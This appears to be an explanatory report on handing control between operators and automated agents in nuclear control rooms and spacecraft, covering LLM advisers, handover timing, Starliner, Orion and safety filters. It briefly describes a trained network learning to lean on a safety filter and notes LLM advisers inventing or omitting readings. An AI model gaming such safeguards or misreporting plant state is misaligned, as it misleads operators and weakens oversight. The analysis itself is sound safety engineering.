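Once a crew believes it knows what is wrong, it follows a procedure. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) describes computerised procedures as an emerging alternative to paper for old plants that will run longer than planned and for new designs.

A guide from the engineering association IEEE sorts computerized procedure systems into three types. For the step "Check that the relief valve is closed; if it is not, close the block valve", a type 1 system shows the text on a screen much as it would appear on paper, and the operator finds the valve indicator. A type 2 system shows the valve's reported position beside the step and works out whether the condition holds. A type 3 system also has a button on the page for closing the block valve. The most automatic type 3 systems carry out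 a series of steps once the operator starts it, and stop at set points for approval.

At Three Mile Island, a type 2 system that read the same circuit as the valve light would have wrongly marked the step as complete, and a type 3 system would have gone on to the next step. Tests with false green ticks at the Halden Reactor Project showed that people can easily overlook this kind of error.

Choosing a procedure can take more judgement than following it. Halden researchers ran simulated emergencies with 14 Swedish crews, and later with five American and six more Swedish crews, and examined the decisions crews made on their own initiative. One scenario for the first 14 crews combined a ruptured steam generator tube with a broken steam line. The generators were soon isolated, so the usual radiation signal was missing, and the crews had to recognise the rupture from an unexpected rise in water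 level in one generator. An operator who waited for the radiation alarm before opening the tube rupture procedure would have lost time despite following every written step correctly.

Operators also need judgement within a procedure. A step may require them to check whether a level is stable when it is drifting slowly, or to wait for a temperature that is taking too long to fall. They have to know the step's purpose to decide what to do. Software can compare a level with a limit, but the limit may not suit a plant with two faults at once.

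*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) discusses computerised procedures whose automation can change with the situation, and how these might affect safety through the operators' performance. Such a procedure could check routine steps itself and return the difficult ones to the crew. The crew would then need to know whether the software or a person is checking each step, because a step could go unchecked if they wrongly assumed the software was checking it.

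Small modular reactors add a complication because one control room may run several of them. Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim designed a procedure tool called HELP for such control rooms and tried it in a simulator with licensed operators. They note that designers have little guidance for them. An operator with three reactors on the screens could follow the right procedure for the wrong reactor, which is rarely possible with paper procedures in a single-reactor control room.

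### Language models as advisers for plants

A language model can both suggest the cause of a fault and find the procedure for it. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to a test facility at Texas A&M. The facility uses four electric heaters, with a total power of 15.7 kilowatts, instead of nuclear fuel. They heat fluid in the first of three connected loops, and a motor moves a dummy control rod.

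An operator types a question, such as whether it is safe to raise the power. The software collects the latest temperatures, pressures, flow rates, voltage, current and rod position, calculates a few more values, and adds them to the question as structured text. The model's answer appears on the operator's display. The model depends on what the software puts into that text. If the text contains only the latest values, it doesn't show whether a temperature has been steady or climbing for an hour.

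Calculated values need particular care. The facility generates no electricity, so the software multiplies the heating power by 0.45 to estimate how much a real plant would produce. At 5 kilowatts of heating, that gives 2.25 kilowatts. Elsewhere, Lim and colleagues give 1.889 kilowatts for the same heating power, apparently because they multiply the heat that reaches the third loop by 0.45 instead. A model that repeated the first figure would report its input correctly but could still mislead an operator who had the second in mind.

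Language models can also introduce errors. A model generates a likely continuation of its text, and when a value is missing, a typical value can be a likely continuation. If a steam generator's radiation monitor has failed, the model might still write that radiation is normal, since most reports about healthy generators contain that phrase. A summary of 40 readings can also leave out the one that contradicts the diagnosis, even if every sentence in it is true. If the operator's question names a suspected cause, the answer is most likely to include the readings that fit it.

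Readers can easily attribute published accuracy figures to the wrong part of such a system. The test facility's main accuracy figure, a typical temperature error of 1.42 degrees, is for a separate neural network that forecasts sensor readings ten seconds ahead, and doesn't measure whether the language model's advice is right. In another test, that network helped a simulation predict the facility's state after a change in power, and the simulation estimated the electrical output at 1,096 watts instead of 1,889. If a language model turned this forecast into a confident sentence, it would repeat the error and hide the forecast's uncertainty.

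Studies with people also have limits. The test of NuHF-Claw included no licensed operators. *Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) describes a trial of a language-model assistant called Harmony with seven people, partly at a simulated Mars base in the Utah desert. The trial measured user experience, but people can enjoy using an assistant that gives wrong answers, so a good score would not show that its advice was safe.

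A more useful test would give an adviser simulated faults with known causes and separately count its false statements, omissions of important facts and wrong procedures. The testers could remove one reading to check whether the adviser reports it as missing, or put a wrong cause into the question to check whether the adviser accepts it. Licensed crews would then work through the same faults with and without the adviser, including some faults the adviser gets wrong. Three Mile Island, where the valve signal read "closed" while the pipe below the valve got hotter, would make a good test case.

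## Handing control from agent to operator and back

Unlike software that only advises the crew, software that runs part of a plant or flies a vehicle eventually has to hand control to an operator, either because a fault has gone beyond what it can handle or because the next task needs a person. The operator usually hands control back once the trouble is over.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, call a bad transfer of control a major hazard of automating a reactor with AI. They argue that a plant should move to high automation only if the risk of transferring control is acceptable in both directions. Their example comes from conventional automation. In 2010, operators at the American plant Arkansas Nuclear One did not complete the switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods, and reactor power rose too high within about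 40 seconds.

One incident does not show how often transfers of control go wrong. The source cited for the claim that the transition is highly risky is a 2024 paper by Seth Baum about AI systems seizing power from humanity, not about transfers of control between an agent and an operator.

### Six steps and a deadline

A handover starts when the agent or the operator detects that one is needed. An alert gets the operator's attention, and the operator rebuilds situation awareness, which may have faded while the agent was doing the work. The operator then accepts control, stabilises the plant or vehicle, and confirms who is in charge.

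Mascherona and colleagues looked for ways these steps could fail using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if a person or machine omitted an action, took it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. A machine may request help only after the critical phase has begun, or stop checking for trouble before the operator has fully taken over. An operator may ignore the request, accept control without understanding the state of the plant, or leave the transfer half done. An operator may also hand a task to a machine that is already showing faults. The analysis lists failures for designers to guard against but does not estimate how likely each one is.

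For a handover to work, the steps have to fit into the time available:

detect + alert + rebuild + accept + stabilise + confirm + margin < time before harm

Timing starts when the need for a handover arises, which may be well before an alarm sounds. The margin allows for a slow crew or a wrong first guess. Designers can meet the condition by shortening the steps, for instance with a better display, or by starting the handover earlier.

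### A leak that uses up the controller's capacity

The feedwater controller described earlier shows how much an early start can matter. As a leak grows, the controller opens its valve from 40 per cent by one percentage point every two minutes. The valve reaches its limit after 120 minutes, with the level still at 50 per cent. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

After that, the inflow falls short by a further half a point of valve opening every minute. If each missing point lowers the level by 0.3 percentage points a minute, the total fall after t minutes is:

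fall in level = 0.3 × 0.5 × t² ÷ 2 = 0.075 × t²

The protection system trips the reactor when the level has fallen 30 points to 20 per cent, which takes 20 minutes. The trip protects the core but leaves the crew looking for a leak during an emergency, so the crew has to stabilise the level within those 20 minutes.

Suppose a typical crew needs one minute to detect the problem, one for the alert, ten to rebuild situation awareness, one to accept control, eleven to stabilise the level and one to confirm. That makes 25 minutes, or 30 with a five-minute margin.

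| | Handover when the valve is fully open | Alert when half the spare capacity is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Valve opening | 100% | 70% |
| Time since the leak began | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Water level | 50%, about to fall | 50%, steady |
| Time before the trip | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Time needed, with margin | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Result | 10 minutes too late | 50 minutes to spare |

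The early alert also lets the crew compare gauges and send someone to look at the pipe while the controller keeps the level steady. They take control only when they are ready. A crew that takes over at the limit has to make these checks while the level falls. The fall is deceptive because it starts slowly. After five minutes the level has dropped by less than two points, and after ten minutes, half of the available time, it has fallen only a quarter of the way to the trip.

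Taking over the valve achieves little in either case because an operator cannot open it further than the controller can. The operator can instead reduce reactor power so that the generator needs less water, start the auxiliary feedwater, or isolate the leak.

Crews also differ in speed. If the median time is 25 minutes and times vary as widely as assumed in NuHF-Claw, nearly four crews in five would miss a 20-minute deadline. About one in four would take longer than 30 minutes, so a five-minute margin over the median is thin, but hardly any would need 80 minutes.

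An alert at half capacity leaves too little time for some leaks. If the leak grows twice as fast, the alert still leaves about 44 minutes, but if it grows twenty times as fast, the alert leaves seven and a half. Even an alert at the first movement of the valve would then leave only ten and a half minutes. The agent should therefore calculate how much time is left and sound the alert when either the time or the spare capacity runs low. It should not sound the alert too early, because the valve also moves when the plant changes its output, and an alert at 45 per cent would produce many false alarms. No alert comes early enough for the fastest leaks, so the first response to them has to be automatic.

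### Switching without a jump

The valve can cause trouble if it moves during the transfer. Engineers use the term "bumpless transfer" for a switch between manual and automatic control that leaves the valve where it was.

The feedwater controller is a proportional-integral controller, a very common type. It sets the valve opening u from the error e, which is the target level minus the measured level:

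u = Kp × e + I

The first term is the present error multiplied by a fixed number, Kp. The second, I, is a running total of past errors multiplied by another fixed number, Ki. This second term lets the controller hold the valve at 70 per cent when the level is exactly on target and the first term is therefore zero.

Suppose an operator takes over at that point and holds the valve at 80 per cent for 30 minutes, with the level settled at 48 per cent. The error is 2, and with Kp = 2 the first term is 4. If the controller kept its old total of 70 during that time, switching back to automatic would set the valve to 74 per cent, and the flow of water would suddenly drop. If the controller instead kept adding up errors with Ki = 0.5 per minute, its total would grow by 2 × 0.5 × 30 = 30, to 100. The formula would then give 104, and the valve would jump fully open. A rush of cool feedwater can cool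 the reactor's own water and raise its power.

To prevent the jump, the software sets the running total at the moment of switching:

I = u(manual) − Kp × e = 80 − 4 = 76

The controller's first output is then 4 + 76 = 80, where the operator left the valve, and it moves gradually from there. When control switches to manual, the operator starts from the controller's last output.

A smooth switch can make it harder to notice who has control, because nothing on the plant moves. It also carries the abnormal valve position into the new mode. With its total set to 76, the controller keeps compensating for the leak as if 80 per cent were normal. The display must therefore show the change of mode and keep showing that the valve is 40 points above its usual position.

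When an operator hands control back to an agent built on a language model, the agent's record of events can be out of date. If the operator has closed two valves and finished half a procedure by hand, an agent that resumes from its old notes may repeat a step or undo one. Before resuming, the agent should read the current valve positions from the instruments and ask the operator about anything the instruments do not show.

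### How nuclear designers buy time

Designers of nuclear plants try to give the crew enough time to act, which in much of Europe means at least half an hour. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association expects safety functions to be automatic or passive, so that operators need not act within 30 minutes of the start of an accident, and expects plants to justify any exceptions. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a similar principle for faults that develop in less than about half an hour. Its inspectors judge designs against this principle, but a company may make a case for a different solution.

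The half hour gives the crew time to think, but does not stop them from acting sooner, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling.

The United States has no single half-hour rule for all plants. Designers there can calculate the time for each action with the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. In the 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, designers use the calculation to determine whether a safety analysis may rely on an operator for an action or whether the action has to be automatic. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), applies to the design of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. It divides the operator's time into one interval for diagnosis and another for carrying out the action.

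As an illustration, suppose a designer allows 20 minutes for diagnosis and one minute for each of four switches, and the pump they start needs three minutes to reach full flow. The action takes 27 minutes in total. If the plant would pass a safety limit after 40 minutes, the designer may rely on the operator. If it would pass the limit after 25, the designer has to automate the action or change the plant.

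The current edition is *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which ANS reaffirmed in October 2024. It also covers how a plant validates and tracks its time limits, which matters because a new display or a smaller crew can make an old calculation wrong.

A plant must follow the standard if its licence commits it to. The NRC once considered setting its own criteria for safety-related operator actions, but closed the issue without new requirements. Its staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based emergency procedures and a risk study of every operating plant had dealt with the concern.

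An agent complicates these calculations because it can use up time before the crew is alerted. In the leak example, an analyst who counts from the first alarm finds that the crew has 20 minutes if the alarm sounds at the controller's limit and 80 if it sounds at half capacity, even with the same leak and crew. The analyst therefore has to know when the agent will raise the alarm, which is easy to establish if the agent uses a fixed threshold but hard if it is a language model.

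Passive cooling gives operators much more time. The Westinghouse AP1000, a pressurised water reactor, can cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power. It relies on natural circulation and on water that runs down from a tank above the containment and evaporates. For illustration, if a reactor gives off an average of 20 megawatts of decay heat over three days, and heating and boiling a kilogram of water takes 2.6 megajoules, about 28 tonnes of water boil away each hour. A 2,000-tonne tank would then last about three days.

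This time is available only if the cooling has started. A crew that believes it has three days needs to confirm the flow in the first few minutes, or it may repeat the mistake made with the isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi.

### Starliner's approach to the space station

A spacecraft close to a space station cannot count on having half an hour. On 6 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its thrusters as it approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, carrying NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Sunita Williams. NASA released its investigation report in February 2026.

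Starliner normally flies itself. The crew tested its manual controls for about two hours on the way to the station, according to Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024). The spacecraft steers with 28 small thrusters, each monitored by its fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software. Steve Stich, NASA's commercial crew manager, told SpaceNews that the software switches off a thruster if a reading goes outside its limits, such as when thrust is lower than expected or builds up too slowly.

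During Starliner's approach, the software switched off five thrusters. It based each decision on the readings of one thruster, but together the shutdowns left the craft without full control. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that Starliner temporarily lost control in six degrees of freedom, meaning movement in three directions and rotation about three axes. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), it could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw, the up-and-down and side-to-side turning of its nose, was degraded. It could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again.

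Readers can reconstruct who was flying from the live log in *Following thruster loss, Starliner arrives at the ISS* (Edwards, 2024). The times are those of the log entries, so the events may have happened slightly earlier.

| Time (EDT) | Event | Who was flying |
|---|---|---|
| 11:15 | Starliner is lined up with the station; teams are working on a thruster problem | The spacecraft; the crew is due to take over after a test firing |
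| 11:25 | 260 metres away, about to enter a planned hold | The spacecraft, as far as the log shows |
| 11:38 | A test firing gets a response from all but one of the thrusters tested | The crew |
| 11:47 | The crew finishes its manual-flying demonstration early | The crew |
| 11:53 | The crew is flying to the 200-metre point, with no clearance to go further | The crew |
| 12:12 | Teams are working to restore automatic flight; the 12:15 docking slot is lost | In transition |
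| 12:19 | Starliner is moving back out to 250 metres | Not recorded |
| 12:50 | It enters the 200-metre zone around the station | Not recorded |
| 1:16 | It holds 10 metres out | Not recorded |
| 1:31 | Houston clears it for the final approach | The spacecraft, with the crew monitoring |
| 1:34 | It makes contact with the station | The spacecraft |

None of these accounts gives the minute when full control was lost. *NASA's Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*, published the same day, reports that test firings brought back four of the five thrusters while the crew was flying by hand at the 200-metre hold. The crew must therefore have been at the controls for at least part of the time when the craft could not move forward.

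News reports differ on why the crew was flying. Gizmodo reported that Wilmore had to take over because of the thruster trouble, but judging by the log, a manual demonstration was already planned and the trouble arose around the time of the demonstration. Wilmore and Williams are former test pilots who had practised the day before and were expecting to fly, so they had much less situation awareness to rebuild than an operator called out of routine monitoring. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach*, Williams ran the test firings while Wilmore flew.

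Switching to manual control could not restore the craft's lost ability to maneuver, because a pilot's hand controller depends on the same thrusters as the autopilot. Ground controllers and the crew fired the thrusters that the protective software had switched off one at a time, saw that they responded, and made them available again. A handover plan that covers only the agent and the pilot leaves out whoever can reverse the protective software's actions.

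The investigators approved of the decision to continue to the station. Backing away to try again, or returning directly to Earth, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in more danger. The usual advice to retreat to a safe distance and think applied only partly to docking, because every retreat used the failing thrusters.

On the day, Boeing's programme manager Mark Nappi said the thrusters had worked well and that the conditions set in the software were switching them off. The investigators later blamed the hardware too. The probable causes they named were oxidiser turning partly to vapour, Teflon valve parts bulging and restricting the flow, and the number of firings the guidance software had demanded. The software had therefore probably detected a real fault, and a thruster that passed a short test could still have been damaged. The investigators found that manual piloting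 had not specifically contributed. NASA was still working on the root cause when it released the report. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the next flight is due in January 2027 without a crew, and that astronauts will follow in 2028.

The closer the craft was to the station, the less time there was to prevent harm. At 5 centimetres a second, the speed logged at 50 metres, a drifting craft takes over an hour to cover 200 metres but only 200 seconds to cover the last 10, ignoring the effect of orbital motion on its path. Hold points let the crew and controllers finish a handover and check that it has worked while there is still time to repeat it.

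### Giving control back

Starliner's return to automatic flight followed a sensible order. The teams first showed that four of the thrusters responded, and kept the fifth switched off. Restoring those four gave the craft enough spare thrusters to meet the rules for an approach. The final clearance came only after further checks at the 10-metre hold.

Before returning a task to an agent, the operator should check that the reason for the handover has gone, that the agent has working sensors and equipment, and that it has up-to-date information about what has changed. If a feedwater leak is still growing, for example, automatic control will hide it again. The agent should also be able to decline a task. A controller whose level sensor has failed should stay in manual mode and display the reason.

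Pilots transfer control with a short spoken exchange: one tells the other that they have control, the other replies "I have control", and the first confirms it. An agent can take part in such an exchange, but the final confirmation should come from the equipment. A mode light that comes on when somebody presses a button shows only that the change was requested, which was also the flaw in the valve light at Three Mile Island. The light should show which source is actually controlling the valve. It could then expose the kind of error that occurred at Arkansas Nuclear One, where a switchover was left half complete.

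### When nobody takes over

The operator may also miss the alert or refuse it. If the operator doesn't answer, perhaps because they are busy with something else or have silenced the alert along with several false ones, the agent can repeat it in another form and call a second crew member. The agent should keep controlling the valve until somebody accepts, because if it gave up control at the end of a countdown, nobody would be in charge.

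It also needs a fallback that it can start alone, such as slowly reducing power, or moving a spacecraft to a hold point. The operator's deadline for answering is then:

time to answer = time before harm − time for the fallback − margin

In the leak example, the agent alerts the crew 80 minutes before the trip. If the fallback, reducing power, takes 20 minutes and the margin is 5, the crew has 55 minutes to answer. If the agent alerts the crew only when it reaches its limit, with 20 minutes left, the fallback should have begun 5 minutes before the alert.

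An operator alerted to a growing leak may refuse to take control because a more urgent fault needs attention, the alert looks false, or the agent is better placed to carry on for now. The agent should ask why, since its response depends on the reason. It can continue and say when it will ask again if the operator is busy, or show the readings behind the alert if the operator doubts it. It should never treat the refusal as an acceptance or drop the matter, because the leak keeps growing either way. If they still disagree, the decision depends on who has authority to override.

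Mascherona and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which a machine fails to take control from an operator who has stopped responding. Taking control can also be a mistake, because a quiet operator may be reading a procedure. The agent should first ask for a response, and then take over only the tasks it has permission to do alone.

### What the next shift needs

Control also passes between people when shifts change. With 12-hour shifts, three days of passive cooling span six shift changes, and the agent may be the only team member present throughout.

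A shift change can hide a slow fault. If the feedwater leak begins half an hour before the change, the valve is 55 per cent open when the new crew arrives. The old crew may have seen it at 40 per cent, but the new operator has seen it only at 55 and can easily take that for normal. The agent should report what has changed since the previous shift began, with the normal value beside each reading.

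The agent should also list the instructions it is still following. Suppose someone on the old shift told it to ignore the level alarm on one generator during a test, and nobody cancelled the instruction when the test ended. The new crew will assume that a silent alarm means a steady level. The list should therefore show who requested each muted alarm, changed limit and ignored sensor, and when each one expires. The new crew also needs to know about half-finished procedures and any handover that somebody refused.

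An incoming crew can notice what the outgoing crew has explained away, as a supervisor from the next shift may have done at Three Mile Island. An agent that opens its report with the outgoing crew's diagnosis could make them less likely to notice, so it should give the readings first, then the diagnosis and the evidence against it. The two crews still need to talk, because the outgoing operator may have noticed a smell or noise that no sensor recorded.

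### The handover message

What a handover message has to contain follows from the six steps, since the operator needs something different for each. The agent could send the following for the leak at the 60-minute point:

| Step | What the operator needs to know | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | What triggered the handover | Feedwater valve 70% open; normal is 40% |
| Alert | How much time is left | Reactor trip in about 80 minutes if the leak keeps growing at this rate |
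| Rebuild | What instruments show, what the agent has done, and what it only infers | Both level gauges read 50%. Controller has opened the valve 30 points in an hour. Possible leak after the valve; not confirmed |
| Accept | Which controls will change hands | Feedwater valve only; all other controls stay as they are |
| Stabilise | What could help, what will not, and what cannot be undone | Check the pipe; prepare auxiliary feedwater; consider reducing power. The valve can hold the level for only 60 more minutes |
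| Confirm | Who is in control now, and what happens without an answer | Automatic control has the valve. Power reduction starts in 55 minutes if nobody answers |

The screen can present information in a different order from the steps. An operator who has just heard an alarm first needs to know how much time is left and who has control, and can read the rest afterwards. If three minutes are left instead of 80, the message should give only those two facts and the first action.

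Conventional software can copy most of these entries straight from the instruments into a fixed form. A language model could add the possible cause, marked as an inference. If the model wrote the whole message, an operator with 20 minutes to act would be unlikely to notice an omission or an invented value. A fixed form leaves a visible blank when a reading is missing.

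## Controlling the same system at the same time

In shared control, the operator and the agent act on the same plant or vehicle at the same time, unlike after a completed handover, when one party is in charge of a task. The agent keeps acting after the operator lets go, whereas a feedwater valve in manual mode stays where the operator leaves it. Operators therefore cannot explain what the system is doing from their own commands alone.

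Designers let an operator and an agent share control in four main ways. They give each different variables to control, combine their commands into one, limit what either may command, or let the operator set a goal and leave the agent to reach it. Many systems use several of these.

### The pilot moves the craft and the software steadies it

A docking pilot has to control both the spacecraft's position and its orientation. A thruster that pushes the craft sideways may also turn it. Software can hold the orientation steady while the pilot controls only the position.

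Stephens, Vos and colleagues describe two simulator studies of this arrangement in *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*. Experienced astronauts flew NASA's Orion capsule towards the International Space Station. Each push on a hand controller changed the capsule's speed by a small fixed amount, while conventional automation kept its orientation within half a degree on each axis.

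In 2008, ten astronauts flew the last 20 feet (6 metres) to the docking port. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). NASA requires a rating of 3 or better for normal operations, and nine of the ten astronauts gave ratings that met this requirement, whether the station was still or swaying. Every run ended within an inch of the port's centre. The tenth astronaut gave a 4 and a 5. In that astronaut's run with the swaying station, the station's jets fired moments before contact and reversed its motion, which forced a last-second correction.

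In a 2010 test, five astronauts piloted a capsule that started 300 feet (90 metres) from the docking port. The software slowly turned the capsule to the docking orientation while the pilot lined it up with the port and stopped it. All five gave ratings of 3 or better, but several pushed the hand controller in the wrong direction, mostly when moving sideways. Some said they had to stop to think which way to push, and two asked for the display to show the direction.

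The conditions were favourable. The pilots wore office clothes instead of spacesuits, the simulated navigation had no errors, and 11 of the 15 had been military test pilots.

### Flying Orion on Artemis II

Astronauts first flew the real Orion by hand on 1 April 2026, about three hours into the Artemis II mission. The capsule automatically separated from its rocket stage, turned round in a backflip and stopped about 300 feet from the stage. The pilot, Victor Glover, then flew towards a two-foot target on the stage, according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026). At about 30 feet (9 metres) the crew tried small movements, backed away, and did the same with a second target on the stage's side. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the test lasted about 70 minutes and that Orion then carried out the departure burn automatically.

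Even in this manual flying, the pilot shared control with the software. The pilot turns the craft with one hand controller and moves it with another, but neither controller fires a thruster directly. According to NASA, the flight software reads each command and determines which of 24 small thrusters to fire, and when.

*Orion spacecraft orientation* (2023), published by the European Space Agency, which supplies the module that carries the thrusters, describes two software modes for turning the craft. With six degrees of freedom, the thrusters cancel any drift that the turn causes, so the craft stays on course. With three, the software controls only roll, pitch and yaw. This uses less fuel and needs simpler calculations, but the craft drifts off course and a later burn has to correct it.

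That drift is harmless halfway to the Moon but could cause a collision near a space station. A pilot who had forgotten which mode was on would see movement they had not commanded and might suspect a leaking thruster.

On 4 April, mission specialists Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying in both modes for 41 minutes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. Flight director Judd Frieling says in Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) that the test was meant to provide details on how the three-degree modes behave.

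NASA had scheduled Glover and the commander, Reid Wiseman, to repeat the test on 8 April. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 8* (2026), the crew would have centred a target in the window and then turned Orion's tail to the Sun, but flight controllers skipped the exercise. The service module had developed a problem with its oxygen pressurisation, and controllers wanted to run a propulsion test that evening. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* explains that manual flying would have changed the craft's orientation and disturbed the conditions for the measurements.

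Koch and Hansen flew the deep-space test, but Wiseman and Glover's was cancelled, so NASA cannot compare the two pairs on the same task. The comparison would have been useful because the tests covered both pilots and non-pilots, and NASA is considering opening the commander and pilot positions to a wider range of astronauts, according to CBS News' *Artemis II astronauts head for home, wrapping up final tests and experiments*.

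Most public information about Orion's handling in flight comes from the crew's remarks. During the first test, Glover said the craft was precise and responded almost at once in pitch and yaw, but rolled very slowly. The crew said at a press conference on 16 April that Orion had flown as well as they expected or better, according to SpaceNews' *Artemis 2 astronauts praise performance of Orion*. NASA's first post-flight assessment (2026) covers the heat shield, the landing accuracy, the rocket and the launch pad, but not handling. A later NASA account says the piloting demonstration will inform future docking, but gives no results. The crew's remarks are encouraging, but unlike the simulator ratings, they were not made against fixed criteria.

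### Blending two commands

Some systems combine the operator's and the agent's commands for the same variable. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

u = w × u(operator) + (1 − w) × u(agent)

Here u is the command that reaches the machine, and w is the operator's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. With w = 0.5, u is a simple average.

Averaging an operator's and an agent's commands helps when both are aiming at the same thing and make independent errors. If each places a robotic gripper with a typical error of 2 centimetres, the average of their commands has a typical error of about 1.4 centimetres, because their errors partly cancel. The agent can also smooth out a tremor in the operator's hand.

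It fails when they have different plans. Suppose a rover is heading straight for a boulder 10 metres away and has to be at least 2 metres to one side to get past (all numbers are illustrative). The operator steers 20 degrees left and the agent steers 20 degrees right. Either command would clear the boulder by a wide margin. With equal weights, and left counted as negative:

u = 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0

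The rover drives straight into the boulder, which neither party would have chosen. Giving the operator somewhat more authority does not prevent the collision. With w = 0.7, the rover turns 8 degrees left and is only 1.4 metres aside when it reaches the boulder. It needs to turn at least 11.3 degrees to miss, so it hits the boulder for any value of w between about 0.22 and 0.78.

A blending system therefore has to check first whether both commands belong to the same plan. If they don't, it should follow one of them and show the operator the disagreement. Some designs send the agent's command to the joystick as a gentle push, so the operator can feel the disagreement and resist the push.

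Operators can also develop bad habits from blending. If their commands have only half the normal effect, they may learn to push the control twice as far. If the agent then disengages, the same push turns the rover twice as much as intended.

Blending needs a new command from each party many times a second. A language model that takes several seconds to answer could not supply commands that fast, but it could suggest which side of the boulder to pass.

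### Changing only unsafe commands

Another approach, which engineers call run-time assurance, puts a filter between whoever gives the commands and the machine that carries them out. The filter passes each command on unchanged unless it would lead to danger, in which case it substitutes a safe one.

In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), mainly at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe such a filter for satellites that inspect other satellites at close range. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposes each thruster firing or rotation. The filter works the same way whether commands come from a neural network, a conventional controller or a person, so it could also limit a pilot's commands.

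The designers first define the safe set, which contains every state x of the spacecraft that meets all the safety limits. They write each limit as a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the craft meets it. For a capsule approaching a station, one limit could be that it must always be able to stop in time:

h(x) = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose the capsule is 20 metres from the station and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second (illustrative figures). At 0.4 metres per second it needs 8 metres to stop, so h is 20 − 8 = 12 and the state is safe. If the operator asks for 0.8 metres per second, the capsule would need 32 metres to stop, so h would be −12 and the filter would have to intervene.

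There are two common ways to do this. A switching filter predicts where the command would take the craft. If the path leaves the safe set, the filter switches control to a simple backup controller, which here might brake to a stop. An optimising filter searches for the safe command closest to the one requested. A basic version would cut the speed to 0.63 metres a second, the highest speed from which the capsule could still stop.

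The optimising filters used by Hobbs and colleagues also act before the craft reaches the limit. They require that:

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α grows with h, so the less margin remains, the lower the limit on how fast h may fall. The margin can therefore approach zero but never become negative. If α is one tenth of h per second, a margin of 12 metres may shrink by at most 1.2 metres a second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 0.1.

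An optimising filter interferes less with the mission than a switching filter, but an operator may not notice a small correction. A switching filter is more abrupt, but it can enforce limits that do not fit the formula above. Hobbs and colleagues use one to enforce the limit on total fuel. They describe an ordinary spacecraft's safe mode as a rudimentary form of run-time assurance.

### What the filter has to know

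The filter's guarantee holds only if the filter has correct information about the craft's current state, how the craft responds to commands, where the limits are, and which backup action will keep the craft safe.

If half of the capsule's braking thrust has failed and the filter still calculates with full thrust, the capsule needs 40 metres to stop from 0.63 metres a second but has only 20. It hits the station at about 0.45 metres a second, nearly 15 times the closing speed in Orion's docking simulations. Starliner lost thrusters during this kind of approach. An agent's model of Orion would likewise have to include its slow roll.

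Errors in the measured position are equally dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention NASA's DART spacecraft, which, after a series of faults, collided in 2005 with the satellite it was supposed to approach. NASA's investigators found that DART's estimates of its distance and speed were wrong, so its collision avoidance system took no effective action. A filter that takes position data from the same source as the agent will have the same position errors.

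The limits can be incomplete. A filter that checks only distance and speed will let a capsule spray thruster exhaust onto the station's solar panels. The satellite project's much longer list of limits covers temperature, battery charge, contact with the ground and keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun. One limit requires the craft to be on a path that would miss the other satellite even if the craft lost power and could no longer fire its thrusters, which also protects against failure of the backup action. The project also studied looping orbits around the other satellite in which the craft can wait without using fuel.

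Limits can conflict. For example, a satellite may be unable to point its antenna at the ground and its solar panels at the Sun at the same time. In the project's prototype display, the operator ranks the limits by dragging them up and down a list, and can change their values or switch some off. Operators therefore have more influence over the filter than over the neural network, which they can do little to direct once they have chosen it. They can also weaken a limit without realising what it protects. A planned timeline would show when and why the filter had changed a command, but Hobbs and colleagues left tests with operators to future work.

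When training did not penalise the neural network for triggering corrections, it learned to rely on the filter in risky situations instead of acting safely on its own. Pilots could also come to rely on the filter, approaching faster because they expect it to brake for them. An operator who knows how often the filter has intervened can at least notice this habit.

### Setting a goal and leaving the steps to the agent

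An operator can also give the agent a goal and let it work out the movements. The Surface Avatar experiments, led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with ESA, tested how astronauts might do this with a team of robots. Between 2022 and 2025, six astronauts on the International Space Station took turns commanding robots on a mock planetary surface near Munich. *Everything is awesome if you are part of a robotic team*, a paper on the first experiments, describes the astronaut as a manager who decides how much to delegate to the robots.

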